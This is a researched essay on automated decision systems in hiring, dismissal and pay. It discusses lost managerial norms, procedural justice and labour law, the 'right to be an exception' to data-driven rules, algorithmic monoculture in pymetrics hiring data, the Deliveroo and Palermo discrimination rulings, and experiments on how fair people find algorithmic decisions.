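# Human discretion and the right to contest when algorithms hire, fire and set pay

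## How employers decide, and what software has taken over

An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people by scoring, ranking, classifying or recommending them. Employers use these systems to select applicants, monitor and grade workers, flag some for dismissal, and set or adjust pay. Managers used to make these decisions largely on their own, subject to many unwritten expectations, such as hearing the person out, giving reasons, and making exceptions for unusual cases. Much of the dispute over automated decisions at work is about what happens to those expectations.

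Suppose a warehouse worker's output drops by a fifth and stays there for three weeks. Under the site's rules, three weeks below target is a ground for dismissal. Before applying the rule, her manager asks what happened, learns that she has spent part of every shift training two new colleagues, and keeps her on. A system whose only input is the number of items she picks per hour would apply the same rule without learning about the training. It would warn her after the first and second weeks and dismiss her after the third.

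He used discretion when he kept her on. Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to depart from a rule or score because of the case at hand. He asked because of a tacit norm, an unwritten expectation that people follow about how a decision should be made. A manager can have plenty of discretion but poor norms, and so keep a friend and dismiss a stranger for the same shortfall.

### The stages at which software acts

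Software can affect hiring before anyone applies. Employers often advertise jobs using the same targeting as other online advertising, and the results can surprise them. Patrick Briône describes one case in a policy paper for Acas, the British public body that advises on workplace disputes (his examples date from before 2020). Researchers placed advertisements for science and engineering jobs on Facebook, and the platform was less likely to show them to women than to men, although nobody had targeted men. Advertisers in general pay more to reach young women, so a system built to spend a budget economically showed the advertisements to men more often.

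Screening comes next. The simpler programs search CVs for words that a recruiter has listed, such as a qualification, while others learn from a large set of past CVs what an attractive one looks like. Some employers then have candidates record video answers with no interviewer present, and software scores their words, voice and face. In *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities*, Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025) review the 212 most relevant of 389 publications. They describe systems that handle every stage of hiring, from wording the job posting to ranking candidates by predicted fit. They also point out that hiring deserves particular attention because nobody can appraise or promote a person who was never hired.

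Dismissal begins with monitoring, which collects data on hours, location, speed or customer ratings. A program compares the data with a target and flags any shortfall to a manager or directly to the worker. The last step is termination. Ride and delivery platforms terminate workers through deactivation, which means suspending or closing their accounts so that they can no longer get work. Ordinary employers have a milder version, cutting the shifts of workers whose ratings fall below a minimum.

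Pay is harder to identify as a separate stage because it is seldom set in a single decision. Software awards points or prizes for meeting targets, and the managers who decide raises receive its performance scores. At Uber, software adjusts compensation in real time, according to *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025), a conceptual study of the effects of delegating managerial tasks to software.

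At any of these points, software may determine the decision to a greater or lesser degree. The software is advisory when a person receives a score and then decides. It sets a default when its output takes effect unless somebody intervenes. Under full automation, nobody can intervene. Statutes draw these lines differently. The software's role depends at least as much on how the employer organises the work as on the program. Briône imagines a monitoring tool that identifies poor performers, which a good manager uses to offer them support and a bad one uses to get rid of the bottom tenth of the workforce.

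The same process can inform a human decision about one applicant and fully automate the decision about another. In Briône's account, the German software company SAP put applicants through an automated CV screen and two automatically scored online tests, and only then passed a shortlist to a human interviewer. The interviewer was free to decide about the shortlisted applicants, but those who failed the screen never dealt with a person. *The Algorithmic Management of work and its implications in different contexts*, a paper from the European Commission's research service, holds that management cannot be fully automated in regular workplaces. That is plausible of management as a whole, but for applicants rejected at the first screen, a single automated step was the entire decision.

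### How common it is

Survey results on the subject look irreconcilable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported at least ten of the fifteen tools on the OECD's list.

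Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) found much lower figures when they surveyed workers for *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*. In late 2024 and early 2025, they asked 70,316 people across all 27 EU states whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things that managers or supervisors typically do. Such systems set rosters or shifts for 24% of workers and allocated tasks to 21%. They gave points or prizes to 13% and ranked 12% against colleagues. About 7% could lose shifts automatically if their rating fell too low, ranging from 1% in Finland to 16% in Spain.

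Most of the gap comes from what each survey counted. The OECD counts a firm if it has even one tool of any kind, including one that only records working time, whether the tool covers one department or everyone. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues separated monitoring from management, and monitoring is more common: 37% of EU workers have their hours tracked digitally, and the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief on the same survey, adds that cameras monitor the activities of 14%. Other European sources are closer to the workers' answers than to the managers'. *A new world of work*, from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 17% of workers to a large or some extent and allocates tasks to 16%. Desmarais (2025), reporting for Euronews,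 cites a study for the European Commission in which a quarter of workplaces automated decisions that managers traditionally made. The lower figures are a better guide to who decides.

Firms use software less often when the consequences are more serious. In every country the OECD surveyed, they were less likely to use it to sanction poor performance (14% overall) than to reward good performance (23%). Managers who use the tools mostly like them. Sixty per cent thought their own decisions had improved, partly because they had more autonomy, which suggests that software does not always reduce a manager's discretion. Yet 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the logic of the output.

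Hiring is a large gap in these numbers. None of the OECD's fifteen tools concerns recruitment, and neither do any of the eight practices in the EU workers' survey, so neither source covers applicants who were screened out. A well-known claim is that applicant-tracking systems reject up to 75% of CVs before a human sees them. According to Briône, it came from the founder of a company that helps people with job applications. The figure dates from 2018 and is not a survey result.

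### How a norm drops out

Michael Lipsky, a political scientist, argued that officials such as police officers, teachers and social workers in effect make policy when they adapt general rules to individual cases. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to software in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*. The programs they discuss can fit very intricate patterns, and engineers can retrain them after a mistake. But unlike the warehouse manager, the programs cannot reflect on a new feature of a case at the moment of decision.

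Pääkkönen and colleagues had classifiers and rule-based programs in mind. A language model can take in a worker's explanation, and Konjen thinks such models could bring peer feedback and team climate into evaluations. The obstacle is therefore no longer only technical. Someone still has to recognize that asking workers for an explanation was part of the manager's job, then arrange for the worker to give one, pass it to the model and let it affect the decision.

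Many norms are lost when developers write the software's specification. When developers ask a site's managers how they deal with low output, the managers describe targets and warnings. They don't mention asking the worker what happened, because they consider it ordinary manners and hardly a rule, so it never gets into the specification.

Suppose one manager does bring it up. The developers now need to know which reasons excuse a shortfall, for how long, and who can vouch for them. The manager has never had to spell this out. He can recognize a good reason when he hears one, and he has probably never heard the same one twice. If the developers list only "illness" and "equipment failure", they have specified part of the norm, but their list doesn't cover a worker who fell short while training newcomers.

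They might add training to the list, but the system would then need a way to measure it. A worker who spends an hour showing someone how to work an aisle picks fewer items, and a count of items picked doesn't show why. Konjen writes that algorithmic evaluations leave out mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions because they are difficult to measure, so people who contribute in these ways look worse than they are.

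A recorded fact affects the result only if the system gives it weight. In a hand-written system, a developer sets the weight and may set it to zero because they don't know what weight to give it. In a system that learns from past decisions, the weight comes from the record. A record of dismissals shows whom managers dismissed, but it is unlikely to show the conversations after which they decided to take no action. The system may also learn a norm that nobody would openly defend. Amazon trained a CV screener on ten years of its own recruitment data, in which men were the majority. Briône recounts that the program marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and that Amazon abandoned the project by early 2017.

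A norm that fails at any of these points drops out of the process without anyone deciding to remove it, so workers and unions have no recorded decision to object to. This mainly harms people for whom a rule that works well on average gives the wrong result, and any rule based on averages will give the wrong result for some people.

Discretion tends to outlast the norms that guided it. Pääkkönen and colleagues draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state monopoly where rules governed nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them power beyond their formal position. By the same reasoning, discretion in an automated warehouse should pass to whoever handles what the system leaves open, such as the analyst who sets the target or the administrator who can correct a record. But the analyst has probably never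 met the worker and has no established practice of consulting her.

### The norms as theory and as law

Psychologists use the term procedural justice for the fairness of the way a decision is reached, as distinct from its outcome. In 1980 the American psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which people judge a procedure. It should treat people alike and stay the same over time (consistency), keep out the decision-maker's self-interest and prejudice (bias suppression), and rest on sound information (accuracy). It should also provide a way to change wrong decisions (correctability), take account of the concerns of the people it affects (representativeness), and respect ordinary moral standards (ethicality).

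The warehouse system meets some of these rules and falls short on others. It is more consistent than a manager and doesn't favor friends. But it falls short on accuracy, because a correct count gave a false picture of her work, and on representativeness, because she never got to speak. Whether it meets the rule of correctability depends on whether the employer has given her someone to turn to. Interactional justice is the fairness of personal treatment during a decision, meaning respect and honest reasons. A worker may have had a hearing and an appeal and still learn of her dismissal from a form message. Experiments have tested how much people mind such treatment.

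Some legal systems wrote parts of this down long before the software existed. The main international text is the Termination of Employment Convention (*C158*, 1982) of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. Article 4 requires a valid reason for dismissal, connected with the worker's capacity or conduct or with the operational needs of the business. Under Article 7, an employer that wants to dismiss a worker over conduct or performance must first let the worker answer the accusations and offer a defence, except in cases where it would be unreasonable to demand this of the employer. Article 8 lets the worker appeal to an impartial body such as a court or arbitrator.

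Only 37 states had ratified the Convention by December 2025, according to slides from the ILO's *Normative Webinar* (2025), and they may exclude workers on fixed-term contracts, on probation or in short casual jobs. Courts have nonetheless treated its central idea, the right to be heard, as older than the Convention itself. In *Bank and General Workers' Union v. Public Service Association* (2001), the Industrial Court of Trinidad and Tobago described this right as a common-law principle of natural justice that the international standard merely restated.

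Britain's Acas *Code of Practice on discipline and grievance procedures* (2015) is more detailed. Under the code, an employer should establish the facts, tell the employee in writing what the problem is, and hold a meeting where the employee can respond, present evidence and call witnesses, with a companion present if the employee wishes. The employer should give a dismissed employee the reasons as soon as possible and a chance to appeal, wherever possible to a manager not previously involved in the case. Breaking the code does not by itself make an employer liable, but employment tribunals take the code into account. They can raise an award by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably ignored the code, or reduce the award by up to 25% if the employee did.

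The two texts differ in how far they require a person to be involved, which nobody had much reason to notice when they were drafted. Article 7 does not specify who must listen to the defence, so an online form that feeds a program might satisfy its wording, though hardly its drafters' intent. The Acas code is stricter because it reserves the decision to dismiss for a manager with the authority to make it. Neither text helps job applicants, because both cover only people who are already employed.

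The informal part of a manager's work is also hard to put into written procedure. The 2015 code recommends "a quiet word" as often enough to settle things, but only in its foreword, which has no statutory force. Acas (2026) proposed in July to bring early and informal resolution into the code proper, where tribunals would have to consider it, but also said it wanted to avoid making informal approaches too formal. In the same consultation, which closed on 23 September 2026, Acas asked whether using AI in disciplinary and grievance processes raises issues that it should address. Any new code needs the Secretary of State's approval and must go before Parliament.

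In the United States, by contrast, most private-sector employment is at will. The employer may end it at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for none, without hearing the worker first. The exceptions are that discrimination law rules out certain reasons, many union contracts demand just cause, and some public employees have a constitutional right to respond before they lose their jobs. For everyone else, whether a manager asked "what happened?" depended on custom and the manager's good sense. Unless one of the newer statutes on automated decisions applies, an American employer that installs the warehouse system breaks no general rule if it fires workers without asking. The OECD found these tools most widespread in the United States.

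## People the rule does not fit

The warehouse worker is an outlier, meaning someone whom a rule misjudges even though it works well on average. Better software would prevent some dismissals like hers, but some errors of this kind come from the way software learns from past cases.

### Why a good average leaves some people out

A developer who trains a model supplies, for each past person *i*, the recorded facts *xᵢ* and the right answer *yᵢ*. The training procedure then looks for the rule *f* with the lowest average penalty:

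(1/*n*) × Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of people and *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. Each person makes up only one *n*th of the total, so the procedure will make a bad error about one person if that makes its answers about many others slightly better.

Suppose 100 workers have identical records, each a fifth below target for three weeks, but 90 have stopped trying and 10 have been training newcomers. The rule has to treat all 100 alike. Dismissing everyone produces 10 errors and keeping everyone produces 90, so a rule chosen to minimize errors will dismiss them all, and its developer can report 90% accuracy. Adding a million more records of the same kind would confirm the proportions without showing which workers belong to which group.

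The employer could decide that wrongly dismissing someone is ten times as bad as wrongly keeping someone. Dismissing all 100 workers would then score 100 penalty points and keeping them all would score 90, so the rule would switch to keeping everyone, including the 90 who had stopped trying. Changing the weights lets the employer choose which errors it prefers, but it has to learn something new about the workers to avoid both kinds.

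*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) starts from this problem. Accuracy is an average, so an employer can't tell from a high score whether the rule suits a particular applicant. The employer also can't list the exceptions in advance, because if it could, it would correct the rule for them. The paper gives four causes of exceptions. Most of its examples come from outside employment, but each cause has a counterpart at work.

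Sampling bias means the data contain too few people of some type. Suppose a vendor trains a hiring model on 50 current employees, and 2% of good employees in general came to the job after years of caring for a relative. The chance that the sample includes nobody with that history is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If it includes one such person, she still has little influence on the average.

A model with limited capacity is too simple to capture the pattern in the data. In a call centre, very short calls may come from agents who brush customers off, and very long ones from agents who are lost. A model that can only fit a straight line between call length and quality can't give low scores to both. If it scores shorter calls higher, it will overrate the brusque agents and underrate a good one who handles difficult calls.

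Distribution shift occurs when an employer uses a model on people or conditions unlike those in the training data. A model trained on delivery times from a flat city will make couriers in a hilly one look slow.

Partial observability means that the fact that matters is missing from the data. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a computer science department that admits graduate students based only on their undergraduate subject and grades, and so may turn away people with relevant work experience. The warehouse worker is another example, because nobody recorded the training. More varied data, a more flexible model or retraining on local records might help the former carer, the call-centre agent and the courier, but would not help her.

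The more facts a model takes into account about a person, the fewer similar people it has to learn from. A recruiter's database may hold thousands of applicants with a nursing degree, but only two who also have a career break and a year in logistics. A prediction based on those two is closely tailored but not very reliable.

### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose that people should have a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. An employer could not presume that its rule suited everyone. Before harming someone under the rule, it would have to take reasonable care to establish that she was not an exception. It would have to take more care when the harm was greater. One of their precedents is *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because the sentencer has to consider the individual offender and the circumstances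 of the offence.

The right involves three tests. One is individualization, which is how much relevant information about a person the rule uses. A dismissal rule based on pick rates, assigned duties and equipment faults is more individualized than one based on pick rates alone.

Some uncertainty comes from ignorance and would shrink with better information. The rest cannot be reduced when the decision is made. Whether a new recruit does well over two years depends partly on later events, such as who trains her and what happens at home. So even a rule that used every available fact could make predictions too uncertain to justify a serious decision.

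The more harm a decision could do, the more strictly the other two tests apply. A rough prediction may be good enough to decide who gets a reminder about shift times, but not to decide who loses her job.

A person who invokes the right doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. This matters in hiring, because a rejected applicant can't show how well she would have done the job. Cen and Raghavan give the example of deciding by coin toss, which would be right about some people but unfit for a serious decision even for them. A careful employer may make a mistake without violating the right, and a worker can't void a decision merely because she dislikes it.

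They suggest that disputes could follow the pattern of American disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group. The worker would first show that the decision failed one or more of the tests. The employer could respond that it could not have done better without great expense or disproportionate harm to others. The worker could then win by describing a workable alternative. This would move much of the burden of proof to the employer, which can now point to good average performance.

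The proposal fits dismissal better than hiring. An employer who is unsure whether to dismiss someone can be cautious and keep her on while somebody finds out more. When 200 people apply for one job, 199 will be rejected however cautious the employer is. The right could still entitle each applicant to a suitable assessment, but "when in doubt, do less harm" doesn't determine whom to hire. Cen and Raghavan also leave open how to measure harm, and the harm from a rejection can vary greatly depending on how the next employer assesses the applicant.

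### When employers share a model

Suppose a million qualified people each apply to ten employers, and every employer's screening model wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants. The employers may all use the same model, or they may use ten models whose errors are independent.

| Wrongful rejections per applicant | One shared model | Ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 950,000 | about 598,700 |
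| One | 0 | about 315,100 |
| Two | 0 | about 74,600 |
| Three to nine | 0 | about 11,500 |
| All ten | 50,000 | practically 0 |

If errors are independent, a person's chance of ten wrongful rejections is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, compared with one in twenty under a shared model. Each employer wrongly rejects about 50,000 people in both cases, so an auditor who examined only one employer would find the same error rate. The independent models spread their errors over about 400,000 people, most of whom are wrongly rejected once and pass the other employers' screening.

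Real employers fall somewhere in between. Human recruiters share prejudices, and separately built models can resemble each other. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesised that systems with common components, such as training data or an underlying foundation model, will produce more uniform outcomes. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that few organisations have the resources to build their own systems, which is an economic reason to expect such sharing.

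Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, were the first to measure this with real applicants at many employers. They obtained the records of one vendor, pymetrics, from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. It then used the model to decide whether to recommend each applicant. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them in later applications.

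Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If the ten decisions were independent, with rejection rates of 40% to 50%, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 applicants would be rejected every time. But only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% amounts to about 20 people, and 84% of all applicants applied only once. Forty-two models served more than one employer, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same model.

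The vendor's share of the excess is harder to determine. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, and some people may have failed everywhere because they suited none of the jobs. Differences between applicants can also cause repeated rejections when employers share no software. Suppose ten employers decide separately and each still wrongly rejects 5% of qualified people. If one qualified applicant in ten has an unusual CV and faces a 41% risk of wrongful rejection each time, while the rest face a 1% risk, about 13 in a million would be rejected by all ten employers.

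For comparison, they reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied matched what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality that could make real people fail repeatedly. The comparison therefore shows that widespread repeated rejection is not inevitable in hiring, but it can't separate the effect of a common vendor from the effect of real differences among applicants.

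To simulate how far the exclusion goes, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 sampled applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, though a recommendation only got them as far as a human recruiter. But people don't apply everywhere, and when the simulation limited applicants to jobs that overlapped with their actual applications, they had to apply to 25 positions before the share rejected by all fell below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

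The same data show that an average across positions can hide disparities between groups. American regulators become concerned when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which passes this test. But when each position was tested separately, 10.6% failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

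The data end in 2022 and concern games, so they provide little direct evidence about CV screening with language models. Bommasani and colleagues, citing work from 2025, warn that models from different companies can also reject the same individuals, especially when the models share training data, an architecture or a base model. An employer that switches vendors may therefore get less variety than it expects.

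Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mistaken. (Raghavan also co-wrote the proposal for a right to be an exception, which warned that a popular hiring algorithm could repeatedly overlook the same person.) They argue mainly that sharing a ranking does not change the number of jobs. If two firms each have one vacancy and there are three candidates, one candidate goes without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. Under a shared ranking, the first firm's runner-up gets the second job. The table above makes independent models look better because it uses a fixed pass mark and doesn't limit how many people can pass. With a fixed number of vacancies, the 50,000 people who fail everywhere are matched by others who get jobs they would otherwise have missed.

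This is right about the total, so nobody should read the 5% example as a forecast of unemployment. But while a runner-up benefits when the next firm uses the same ranking, an outlier whom the model wrongly places at the bottom doesn't. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will change its rankings as people gain credentials and perform well in new jobs, and that separate algorithms can also leave the same person jobless year after year. Both can happen, but someone whom every employer screens out lacks the recent job performance that would correct the ranking.

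Hedden and Raghavan do accept that variety among algorithms can benefit employers. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), two firms take turns hiring, each using either its own imperfect ranking or a more accurate one that both can buy. Each firm may do better by buying the common ranking whatever the other does, yet if both buy it, they may hire worse people on average than if both had kept their own. This is because two independent rankings together contain more information than one ranking used twice. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one, though they are unsure whether that is practical. They also point out that discrimination is easier to find and remove with a single algorithm, because it has only one possible source.

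### A ranking that ignored reasons

An applicant can at least try an employer that uses another vendor, but a delivery platform worker faces the same ranking every week. The best-known case concerns Deliveroo, whose Italian riders booked work sessions through an app. Three trade unions sued the company in December 2019, and the ruling of the Tribunale di Bologna (2020) records the unions' description of the system.

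Deliveroo scored riders on reliability and participation. According to the unions, riders lost points for a booked session unless they cancelled at least 24 hours ahead or logged in from the right zone within 15 minutes of the start. The score determined when a rider could book the following week's sessions. Booking opened on Mondays at 11:00 for the best-scoring riders, at 15:00 for the next group and at 17:00 for the rest, when many sessions were already taken. A missed shift could therefore lead to less work later.

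Riders lost points for missing a session whether they had overslept, had a fever or were on strike. The unions argued that this penalised lawful absences. Deliveroo answered that booking was optional, that riders could cancel right up to the start without harming their scores, and that they were always free not to work. It also said that "Frank", the algorithm that gave the case its name, only assigned orders and had nothing to do with booking. On 2 November 2020 Deliveroo stopped using the scores to control access to the calendar and asked the court to close the case. The court refused because the unions also wanted damages and a finding of discrimination.

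On 31 December 2020 the court ruled against Deliveroo for indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale* (Bollettino ADAPT, 2021) quotes the court's objection that the system treated a rider who stayed away for a trivial reason the same as one who was striking or ill. The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publicise the decision. The unions had not produced a list of riders who had lost work. According to *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* (Purificato, 2021), the court declared the booking system "potentially discriminatory".

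Deliveroo's data did not include the reason for an absence, though the company could have asked for it. The gap looks like what Cen and Raghavan call partial observability, but the judge treated it as the company's conscious choice, which is more accurate than calling it a technical limitation. A human dispatcher who got a call from a rider with a fever would hardly have needed a policy to distinguish illness from oversleeping.

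Another Italian court, the Tribunale di Palermo (2023), went further. It considered a delivery company's "excellence score", which rewarded couriers for the number of deliveries they had made in the past 28 days and for working at dinner time on weekends and holidays. Couriers with high scores could book shifts earlier. The company did not know its couriers' personal circumstances, and the court held that a company that makes workers compete for shifts may not deliberately ignore that some of them are disabled, older or caring for a relative. The court called the system "blind" and found that it also discriminated against Jewish couriers who keep the Sabbath. The company might have defended the score by showing a business need for it, but it had argued only that the score protected the couriers.

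These rulings restore only part of the norm that the software dropped, because they cover only reasons connected with a characteristic that discrimination law protects, such as disability, religion or union activity. A rider who missed a session because someone stole his bicycle has an equally good excuse, but he cannot claim discrimination, and neither can the warehouse worker who was training colleagues. Cen and Raghavan make the general point that the people a learned rule misjudges do not divide neatly by demographic group.

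### Does individual justice need a person?

One response is to have a person look at every case that matters. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) examines the principle behind this response, which he calls individual justice. It holds that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this principle.

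A trained model has difficulty with such a principle because it learns from previous cases. A conventional scoring model gives the same result to any two people with the same recorded features. Adding features makes these groups of matching people smaller, but the model still scores each person by how similar people turned out. A manager, by contrast, can learn something about a person that the forms didn't cover and decide that it matters.

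One objection is that managers generalise too, so if individual justice forbids all generalisation, no manager has ever delivered it. The warehouse manager kept the worker on partly because, in his experience, people who fall behind while training others recover afterwards. If he believed her because she seemed sincere, he was relying on how sincere people had looked in the past. Cen and Raghavan concede that humans also depend on averages.

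A weaker version of the principle survives this objection. In Cen and Raghavan's example, a judge can change their view of a defendant after learning that he has children to support, whereas most data-driven rules have fixed inputs. Language models have weakened that contrast because they can also take in an explanation nobody foresaw. They rely on patterns in past text to weigh it, but managers also rely on past experience.

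So the case for human discretion can't rest only on flexibility. It also needs a premise such as that somebody should be answerable for the exception, or that a worker is owed another human being's attention when her job is at stake. Those premises are reasonable, but they don't follow from the fact that models generalise.

One objection to making exceptions is that treating like cases alike is itself a norm. Aristotle held that justice requires it, but also that general rules cannot settle some matters rightly, and workplaces face the same tension. If the manager spares one worker who missed her target while training newcomers, he owes the same to the next worker in her position, or the exception begins to look like favoritism. In Leventhal's theory, consistency is also the first of the rules people use to judge a procedure.

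To be consistent, however, an employer must first decide which cases are alike. The worker who trained her colleagues has the same pick rate as one who spent the time on his phone, even though they used their shifts very differently. The same issue decided the Bologna ruling, because Deliveroo applied one rule to every absence and the court thought the absences were different. An employer can therefore make an exception and still be consistent if it records the reason and applies it to the next person. Over time these exceptions become new rules, and the hardest cases are then the ones those rules don't anticipate.

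Binns himself sees a tension between individual justice and consistency, and he identifies a problem that stated reasons don't remove. When software decides most cases and people review only some, those people may apply their judgment unevenly, which creates a new inequality. Suppose an employer lets a manager reconsider any dismissal if the worker writes in within five days. Workers who write fluently, know the procedure and expect someone to listen will get individual attention. The rule will still apply to the others, even if they have better excuses, and a manager's good judgment can't help them because he never sees their cases.

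## Courtesy, reasons and the chance to be heard

When the warehouse manager asked his worker what had happened, her answer saved her job. Suppose she had no excuse and he dismissed her after hearing her out. Asking would not have changed the outcome, but most people would think worse of him if he hadn't asked. Courtesy in an employment decision gives the person a chance to add facts and obliges the employer to state its reasons. It also shows respect, because somebody has taken the trouble to talk to them.

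Psychologists think people may value such treatment because a fair procedure can catch and reverse mistakes, or because being treated fairly shows them that they count, even when there is no mistake to correct. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites two older findings that fit the second explanation. Folger found in 1977 that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. Lind and colleagues found in 1990 that having a say made people judge a decision fairer even when it came too late to change anything.

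If conversation only serves to catch mistakes, an employer with accurate enough software could do without it, but if it also shows people that they count, the employer would still owe them a conversation when the software was right.

### A pay cut with and without reasons

Some of the best evidence that explanations change behaviour comes from *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, in which Greenberg (1990) measured theft in manufacturing plants whose owner had temporarily cut pay by 15%. He compared theft rates during the cut with rates before and after it, and with rates in groups whose pay had not changed. Workers stole more while their pay was down.

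How much theft rose after a pay cut depended on what managers told workers about it. At a plant where managers explained the cut poorly, thefts more than doubled, then fell back to normal when full pay returned, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Study Ties Unexplained Pay Cuts to Thefts*. At a comparable plant with an identical cut, managers explained the reasons thoroughly and sensitively. Theft rose there too, but by less, and the workers felt less unfairly treated.

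Since workers at both plants lost the same share of pay, the size of the cut can't explain the difference in theft. Theft is also a better measure than a questionnaire, because people can say they feel wronged without acting on it. But with only one plant for each kind of explanation, some other difference between the plants might have contributed. The better explanation also combined more information with more sympathy, so the study can't show which one the workers responded to.

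*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) cites research with similar findings on dismissal. How fairly people thought a company had handled layoffs predicted whether they would help recruit for their former employer and how much they wanted layoffs to be regulated. These are correlations, and people who dislike an employer for other reasons may also judge its procedures harshly.

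### Being reduced to a number

Newman and colleagues studied how people react when software makes such decisions. They predicted that people would disapprove because they would see software as reducing them to less than they are. There was also a reason to expect approval, since software promises the consistency and freedom from bias in Leventhal's rules.

They divide this reduction into two steps. Quantification means turning the qualities of a person's work into numbers, such as the warehouse's count of picks per hour, or leaving out whatever does not fit. Decontextualization means judging each piece of information without considering how it bears on the others, for example by reading a low count without asking what else the worker was doing that week.

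In their first experiment, 199 people recruited online read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Some read that division managers had chosen the people, others that an algorithm had. On a seven-point fairness scale, the managers' decisions averaged 4.92 and the algorithm's 4.21, a gap of half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.50). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader from the managers' group would give a higher rating than one from the algorithm's group about 64% of the time. The gap was about the same for promotions and layoffs.

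On average, the readers thought the software considered more factors than the managers did (7.5 against 6.0), and just as much quantitative information, such as hours worked. But they thought it gave less consideration to leadership, attitude and potential (*d* = 0.66), and this belief accounted for part of the fairness gap.

The largest experiment found a much smaller effect. Newman and colleagues invited more than 13,000 employees of a private university to comment on a new way of deciding promotions, layoffs and pay, and 1,654 completed the survey. The employees knew that personnel practices were about to change, but not how. Those who read about an algorithm rated the process 3.35 for fairness, compared with 3.52 among those who read about a human resources team (*d* = 0.11). By the same bell-curve calculation, the team would get the higher rating about 53% of the time, where 50% would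 mean no difference. Reading about the algorithm also slightly reduced how committed people felt to the university (*d* = 0.16).

The criteria affected employees' sense of fairness slightly more than who ran the process. Employees thought the process less fair when it emphasised hours, profitability and completed projects than when it emphasised leadership, attitudes and potential (*d* = 0.18), even when a human team ran it. A manager who considers only such figures can therefore provoke some of the same resentment as software.

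The other three experiments tested possible remedies. One presented participants with a company's process for setting year-end bonuses, and varied the role software played in it. Letting human resources staff adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10% did little to make the process seem fair. It seemed fairer when staff decided and could consult an algorithm if they wished. Processes run mainly by software scored about half a standard deviation below those run mainly by people (*d* = 0.47).

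In another experiment, 197 students read about a performance review in which employees recorded a video explaining their achievements and difficulties, to put their sales figures in context. Either a manager or an algorithm would then assess the video and the figures. Even with this chance to explain, participants thought the algorithm's review less fair than the manager's (*d* = 0.39) and more likely to reduce employees to a number (*d* = 0.75). Some of this distrust was reasonable, because the description said the reviewer would judge honesty from the video, and a reader might well doubt that software could do that.

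In the last experiment, 213 students prepared for video interviews that they believed could lead to real job opportunities. Some read a detailed description of what the evaluator would look for. The description made a human evaluator seem fairer (*d* = 0.46) but did not make an algorithm seem fairer. Without it, students did not rate the two differently. An employer that publishes its scoring criteria may therefore gain less goodwill than it expects, although the criteria could still help someone dispute a score.

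### What people miss in a machine's decision

Ratings don't show what people mean when they call a process unfair. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about 15 invented cases in which a computer had decided against someone. In one, a system automatically turned down an employee who had applied for a promotion. "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" one participant said sarcastically, and called such a decision impersonal. Another felt there was no "sense of negotiation", and a third called the computer "rude".

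Others doubted that such words applied at all. One participant found it hard to judge a computer morally because it only does what someone has told it to do. Psychologists measure interactional justice with questions such as whether people could express their views. Binns and colleagues dropped these questions from their questionnaire because early testers found them hard to interpret in an imagined interaction with a computer.

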